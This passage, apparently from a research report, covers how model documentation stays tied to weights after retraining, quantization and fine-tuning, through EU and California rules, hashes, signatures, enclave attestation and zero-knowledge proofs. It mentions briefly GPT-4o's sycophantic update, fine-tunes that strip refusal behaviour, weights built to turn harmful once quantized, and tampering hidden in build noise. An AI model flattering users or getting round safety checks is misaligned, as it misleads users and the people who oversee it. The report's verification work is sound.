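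The same approach could cover a probe. A developer might commit to retraining a model only on new examples of the same kind, running 1,000 stored harmless requests through each new version, and releasing a version only if between 5 and 20 of those requests reach the probe's threshold. This commitment would cover every version the developer releases under the plan, rather than a single checkpoint, as a stated false-positive rate does. Readers would still have to trust the developer to run the test, or ask for the results.

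Such a plan covers only the properties its author thought to test. OpenAI's evaluations before the GPT-4o update in April 2025 did not specifically test for sycophancy, so a plan based on the same evaluations would have allowed the release. Plans also suit a device with one narrow purpose better than a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list all its uses.

### When a retrained general-purpose model counts as the same model

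A general-purpose model has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. The Commission instead defines "model" broadly in its guidelines. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, even after release, counts as development of the same model. The Commission gives distillation, quantization and merging as examples of techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

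Under this definition, Mistral-7B v0.1 and its chat model would be one model, although Shire and Kim found that a probe threshold set on the first failed on the second. Even with this broad definition, the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. But "the model" in a legal document can then refer to many checkpoints, while a test result or a finding about activations comes from one of them.

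The rules are different if another company makes the change. The Commission treats this company as the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. As an indicative criterion, it uses the amount of computation:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

A company above this threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data, so it can add to the original provider's documentation without repeating every earlier measurement. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks.

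### A worked example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations

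Suppose the company with the customer-service model fine-tunes it on 3.2 million tokens, or 6,400 conversations of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 0.00002% of the original compute. The Commission's guidelines include a second method, which multiplies the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. With the values in one of their examples (300 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation), the fine-tuning would take a single processor about 15 minutes.

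The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the criterion is met if the new training used more than a third as many tokens as the original training. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, about 1.6 million times as many as it used.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which retraining a 7-billion-parameter model would reach after about 790 billion tokens. In this example, the fixed threshold is about six times lower than the one based on the original compute, but it is still far more compute than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

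### The case for and against counting compute

The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, and estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's compute treats small and large models alike, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same data requires more compute. The high threshold also avoids burdening small developers. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

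A test based on effects would be much harder to apply. Every hobbyist who uploaded a fine-tune would have to measure its capabilities and risks just to find out whether the law required documentation. Testers might also disagree about the same model, whereas two people who know the number of tokens should calculate nearly the same compute.

The main objection is that compute doesn't measure what changed. DeepSeek's distillation of Llama-3.1-8B is a good example because Tsatsos measured its effect. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, and Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if every sample had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each one three times, the total would be 24 billion tokens, or 0.16% of Meta's total. That is about 1/200 of the threshold, yet Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 35 degrees.

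The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in a distillation, so the training of R1, whose outputs shaped the new model, would not be counted. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the work done on the modified model, but it leaves out the kind of influence that Chae and colleagues call hidden heritage.

More compute doesn't necessarily mean more change, either. In Shire and Kim's safety fine-tunes, 25 steps damaged a probe's threshold more than 400 steps did, although 400 steps take about sixteen times as much compute. The subject of the data mattered more than the amount, and the compute criterion doesn't depend on the subject.

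The Commission could reply that these are the wrong tests, because its criterion decides who takes on a provider's duties, and a company shouldn't have to take them on just because a probe needs a new threshold. That is a good answer for most fine-tunes, but it is weaker where a small modification changes a model's risks. A short fine-tune can remove the "wrapper" that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Jain and colleagues warned. A company that did this to one of the most advanced models might significantly change its systemic risk with a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

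It isn't clear whether the law would reach such a case. In the guidelines, the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as creating a new provider. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since under its wording modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities and plans to keep looking for other criteria that small companies could use.

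The criterion is therefore a workable way to allocate legal duties, but the original documentation may not describe the modified model even when the modification falls below it. If the company with the customer-service model sells it as part of a high-risk system, the rules for those systems will apply no matter how little compute the company used to modify it.

### The Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the information the Act requires in one template. Most entries are design statements and training records, such as the architecture, the training process and the origin of the data. It also has entries for the earlier models a modified model derives from and, where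 available, evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the published files.

Companies that sign the transparency chapter agree to update the Form after relevant changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The old versions matter to anyone investigating a past incident because they show what the provider claimed at the time. The Form doesn't cover how the model represents anything internally.

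The Code's safety chapter sets a stricter rule for models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed the model's capabilities. If the signatory plans such a change, it must finish the update before making the changed model available. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

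This trigger depends on the argument in the report, regardless of how much compute the retraining used. If a company argued that a model was safe partly because a probe detected dangerous requests, evidence that the probe had stopped working would be a reason to update the report. But the company would need to look for that evidence, and a six-month interval is long for a model that may change several times within it.

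### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The report must include the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers can provide this information in a system card. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

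The required contents are therefore mostly design statements. Only the largest companies must include measured statements, and none must describe internal representations. SB 53 also doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report. One company could choose a compute threshold, another a drop in test results, and a third a change in a probe's error rate. This lets companies adopt better measures as research improves, but if two companies made the same change to similar models, only one might have to publish a new report.

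## Trials of methods for keeping documentation tied to the weights

The documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice calls for a hash of the published files, or similar evidence of authenticity, only where available. Calculating a hash takes very little compute, and nearly all the more complex methods of tying documents to weights depend on one.

### Hashes, revisions and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. If a model card gives the hash of the weights its author tested, a user can hash a downloaded copy and compare the two. If they match, the card's test results describe the user's weights, provided the author told the truth.

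A pinned revision identifies a whole repository at one moment, including the model card. Correcting a spelling mistake in the card therefore creates a new revision, even though the weights are the same. A card also can't contain the identifier of its own revision, because adding the identifier would create a new revision with a different identifier. Hashes of the weight files are more practical for tying a measurement to a model.

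A signature also identifies the publisher. *Sentry* (2025) describes the process in Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash, and the user hashes the downloaded file and verifies the signature. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue under a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing, which covers the hashes of the files in a model's directory. But anyone who downloads a model to run it still has to check the signature manually.

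If the directory includes the card, the signature shows only that the publisher released the card and the weights together. The company with the customer-service model could validly sign its new weights along with the original model's card. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also points out that current checks cover the model file but not the software and hardware that run it, and that they cannot efficiently link evidence about training data to the resulting model.

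A hash also doesn't show how much changed. When Mistral enlarged its base model's vocabulary, the main body of the network stayed bit-for-bit identical, but a hash of the complete weights would have changed as completely as after a full retraining. Hashing each weight matrix separately would have shown which matrices were the same, but not whether the changes to the others mattered.

### Quantized copies

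Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, often made by a third party, whose hash never matches the original's. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could still verify such a copy's origin by repeating the quantization and comparing the results bit for bit. They looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models.

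None of the 198 quantized files recorded everything the test required. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148, but none of the files or their cards fully described the software build used for quantization. The file format has no field for this information, which partly explains the count of zero. Someone could have reproduced at least three of the files by guessing the missing settings.

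The build matters because processors can calculate a × b + c in two ways. Some round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.004 is 1.24 if the processor rounds once and 1.23 if it rounds twice. Quantization software uses such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights, and a slightly different scale can change the stored numbers.

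Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the cards, and seven after adding the rounding setting and the precision used for each matrix. The calibration data had to be the publisher's own file. When they recalculated it from the same text, the values typically differed by about 0.005%, enough to change 141 of the 335 matrices in the quantized model.

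These differences can be harmless. Two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in the rounding setting had perplexities (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better) of 10.750 and 10.744, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A copy that fails a hash comparison may therefore be practically the same model. Quantization damaged Duan's probes far less than fine-tuning did, but both change the hash.

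Liu and Tsai found that accepting any copy close enough to the expected one can let tampering go undetected. Someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at scattered positions without exceeding the differences between honest builds, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit to the model's word table. They therefore recommend exact reproduction. The person who makes the copy would sign a list with the hash of the source weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration file, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer.

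Signing a quantized copy alone would prove who made it but not which weights it came from. Even if someone can reproduce the copy exactly from the original weights, the original's test results may not hold for it. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well but become harmful when quantized, and an honest quantization would reproduce the same harmful copy.

### Laminator

A hash next to a test score identifies the model, but readers still have to trust whoever ran the test. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the need for this trust with an enclave, a region of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system.

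To certify an accuracy figure, a developer starts an enclave containing a short measuring program. The processor records a hash of the program and its libraries. The program reads the model and the test data, hashes both, calculates the accuracy, and writes a fragment of a model card that identifies the model by its hash. The hardware then signs the result with a key that the developer can't use outside this process. In simplified form, the certificate is

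signature(hash of program, hash of model, hash of test data, accuracy)

A reader's software checks the signature against the processor manufacturer's certificates and checks that the program's hash matches that of a program approved for this kind of claim. It can then merge several fragments on accuracy, fairness or training data into one card. If the developer retrains the model, the new weights have a different hash, so readers can see that the old certificate belongs to a different model.

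Duddu and colleagues measured how much time the hashing and signing added.

| Certified claim | Added time |
|---|---|
| Share of a group in the training data | 0.36–2.05% |
| Training on the stated data | up to 0.32% |
| Accuracy on a test set | up to 0.35% |
| A single answer | about 40–3,955% |

The relative overhead for single answers looks so high because each hardware signature took about 30 milliseconds, while the smallest model made its whole prediction in less than one. Signing with an ordinary key, which the hardware certifies once, cut the added time for that model from 29.67 to 0.88 milliseconds.

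The percentages compare the system with the same job run without hashing and signing, so they exclude any slowdown from running inside an enclave. The largest model had only 14.7 million weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has over 500 times as many.

Duddu and colleagues say the system can certify any property that a developer can express in Python. That would include a probe's false-positive rate at a given layer, although they tested only the four kinds of claim in the table. Nobody could accidentally carry a certified probe result over to retrained weights.

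The certificate guarantees that the calculation took place, but not that it was sensible. Duddu and colleagues note that their system can confirm that a developer used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the developer's version of it works. A developer could likewise obtain a valid certificate for a high score on an easy test. Readers also have to trust the hardware. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on enclaves, and anyone who extracted a signing key could certify false claims.

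### Certified updates and confidential audits

An overlapping group, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), extended the idea to language models in *PAL*M*. They used a protected virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100, an AI processor with its own protected mode. For a fine-tune or a quantization, the certificate includes hashes of the old model, the new model, the tokenizer, the settings and any training data. It is therefore a training record that identifies the exact checkpoints before and after the change.

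Training data for language models may not fit in protected memory, and training software usually reads the examples in random order. The system hashes each example as the software reads it and multiplies the hashes together. Because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, the system can detect a changed example regardless of the reading order.

The overhead was under 11% for common operations in tests that included fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Two data-processing steps took about 60% and 74% longer when the data stayed on disk, but less than 0.5% longer when it fitted in protected memory. These figures are again relative to a machine already running in protected mode.

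With such a certificate, a developer couldn't silently omit a training step between two certified checkpoints. But the data hash identifies a dataset without revealing who or what wrote it, so the heritage that worried Chae and colleagues could remain hidden. The certificate also wouldn't show what happened inside the model. Duan's safety add-ons, trained with different seeds, could all have had valid certificates, and a reader couldn't have told from the certificates which add-on had damaged the probes most.

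Companies may object that testing by outsiders would expose their weights, and auditors may want to keep their test questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addressed both concerns by having the company and the auditor send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes only the score and hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A user who later queries the model in another enclave can receive a certificate linking the answer to the audited weights. None of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered outsiders a way to verify this link.

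Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because its enclaves ran only on ordinary processors. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits, produced about two tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a graphics processor running the 16-bit version produced 202 per second at $0.12. They expected protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that protection didn't yet extend across several such processors, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between graphics processors.

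The prototype can also certify that a quantized model came from a particular original, so that a company can have the small model audited and deploy the original. But a certificate of origin evidently doesn't make one version's score a reliable substitute for the other's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the 16-bit version 58.9%. Precision may explain only part of that gap, because the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

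### Proofs without protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs. Its guarantee rests on mathematics rather than on trust in a processor manufacturer. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score.

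Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. These timings cover the main operations, which the researchers benchmarked separately. The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the score strictly applies only to that copy.

The method proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, because proving each training step takes far more computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a 400-step run would take 100 hours. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs of entire LoRA fine-tuning runs on language models, including every update to the weights, but leaves the work of reducing hardware requirements and proving time for the future.

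The proof that takes less computation may be enough for a statement that reports a measurement, since a reader who knows the current model's false-positive rate doesn't need its training history to set a threshold. The objectives that Liang, Guo and colleagues describe all depend on the model's outputs. But the developer commits to each layer's activations as part of the proof, so adding a linear probe, which is only a weighted sum of activations, looks feasible.

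### Automatic card generation

Certificates protect claims already made, but many model cards leave most of their sections empty. NVIDIA's model card generator is meant to fill these sections automatically. It collects a repository's code, configuration files and documents, retrieves the passages relevant to each field, and uses a language model to write the entries. Generating a full card usually takes about a minute.

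NVIDIA reports that the tool filled 91% of the fields with 76% accuracy in its baseline test on third-party models, though a table on the same page gives about 89% and 80%. When NVIDIA removed all the documents and left only code and configuration files, the tool filled 61% of the fields with 28% accuracy. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers completed fields and the second covers only those NVIDIA could verify. NVIDIA says the tool marks missing information as "not found" instead of guessing, but the low accuracy suggests that many of the entries it did write were wrong.

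Even the 76% measures only agreement with the source documents. The tool doesn't run the model or read its activations. If the company with the customer-service model left the original card in its repository, the tool could copy that card's test results into the new one, and NVIDIA's scoring would count them as correct. Comparing configuration settings, as Shire and Kim did, would not have revealed the failed probe threshold in Mistral's chat model either.

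An independent study, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested language models on 2,541 cases in which they had to write a model or data card from a research paper. The reference cards also drew on code repositories and Hugging Face pages. The study found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Because unsupported entries are harder for readers to notice than empty fields, an automatically generated card might look better documented than the sparse card it replaced while containing more false statements.

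An alternative is to help developers write the model card while they still have the model and its test results at hand. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in and update a card inside the notebook where they write their code. In a study with 16 participants, those who used DocML gave more thought to ethical concerns and adopted better documentation habits. The tool can remind developers to measure something, but they have to take the measurement themselves.

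### Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a document that developers would revise throughout a system's life. They argued that issuing a new model card for each version wasn't enough, for three reasons. The effects of a deployed system change as updates accumulate. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. And a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

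A Reward Report has six sections. One covers what the system optimises for and how it might fail, and another covers which outside groups it affects and how it will be accountable to them. The last contains a log of changes to the system, according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023). Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

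The format suits failures like the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In a report on that update, OpenAI would have had to state what it expected from training on thumbs-up ratings and what would count as a bad sign. Excessive flattery is a fairly obvious candidate, so the report might have prompted a test for sycophancy. It might not have, though, because the format depends on designers thinking of the right failure.

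A Reward Report mainly records intentions and observed effects. A change log entry such as "retrained on recent conversations" doesn't identify the resulting weights or describe what they encode. The written examples show that the form is usable, but they are much weaker evidence than a trial in which developers kept a report up to date for years.

### An example of a version-bound record

A developer could combine these methods by attaching each claim to a checkpoint and stating which updates would make the claim unreliable. The table gives an example for Mistral-7B v0.1's chat model, based on the findings of Shire and Kim and of Duan. Mistral did not publish it, and the layer number and the number of stored prompts are invented.

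| Entry | Content | What makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 hash of each file and each matrix | Any change to the weights, including quantization |
| Parent checkpoint | Mistral-7B v0.1, with its hashes | Nothing |
| Training record | Method, settings, order of steps, hash of the data | Further training, until the developer adds it |
| Test conditions | 16-bit weights, plain text without chat markers | A different precision or input format |
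| Probe | Linear, layer 17, fitted to the parent on 4,000 labelled prompts | Nothing, as a description of the probe |
| Ranking | AUC of 0.917 in the parent and 0.911 in this model | Fine-tuning; quantization needs a spot check |
| Old threshold, set on 1,000 harmless prompts | Harmless prompts flagged: 1.01% before, 15.12% after. Harmful prompts flagged: 40% before, 79% after | This update already did |
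| New threshold, set on the same prompts | About 1% of harmless and 35% of harmful prompts flagged | Any update to the weights, or different kinds of prompt |

If a user quantizes this model to 4 bits, the hash no longer matches, so the user reads the last column. The parent is still correct, and the training record lacks only the quantization step. The AUC is probably about the same, and a small test would confirm it. The user has to check the threshold by running the stored prompts through the quantized model and either counting how many the probe flags or using Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check. After a LoRA fine-tune, the AUC would also need a full test.

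The record should include the sample size because it limits how precisely anyone can repeat the result. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 prompts will usually produce between 4 and 17 flags, so a count of 14 would be no reason for alarm. An entry about a refusal direction would also need its noise floor, and a list of features from model diffing would need the method that produced it.

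Reporting the test conditions along with the AUC lets readers see that the measurements used plain text. A careful reader would want them repeated in the chat format before relying on the new threshold.

Repeating the threshold test costs very little computation. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight and token, a third of the Commission's estimate for training. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens and 7 billion weights, that is

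2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

or about ten seconds on the processor from the Commission's example. The expensive parts are collecting and labelling good prompts, and keeping the parent's weights available for methods such as realignment. For a hobbyist with one small fine-tune, the hashes, the parent and an honest "not measured" for everything else would already be a considerable improvement on most cards.

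Publishing the prompts would let other developers train against them, and a company may not want to reveal how its monitor works. It could instead publish a hash of the prompts and have an auditor run them in an enclave. The company could later use the hash to prove that the prompts were the same each time.

A developer can also make the record misleading using only true entries, for instance by testing twenty probes after an update and listing only the three that still worked. Signatures and enclaves do not prevent this, since all three results are real. The developer could reduce the problem by publishing the list of planned measurements before the update, as in a predetermined change control plan, and reporting all of them afterwards, although this would not inform readers about properties left off the list.

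The hardest entries to write are about results whose meaning researchers dispute, such as those from a harmfulness probe. "A linear probe trained on these labels has an AUC of 0.911 on these prompts" is less interesting than "the model represents harmfulness at layer 17", but it will still be true of that checkpoint if researchers later decide the probe was detecting something else.
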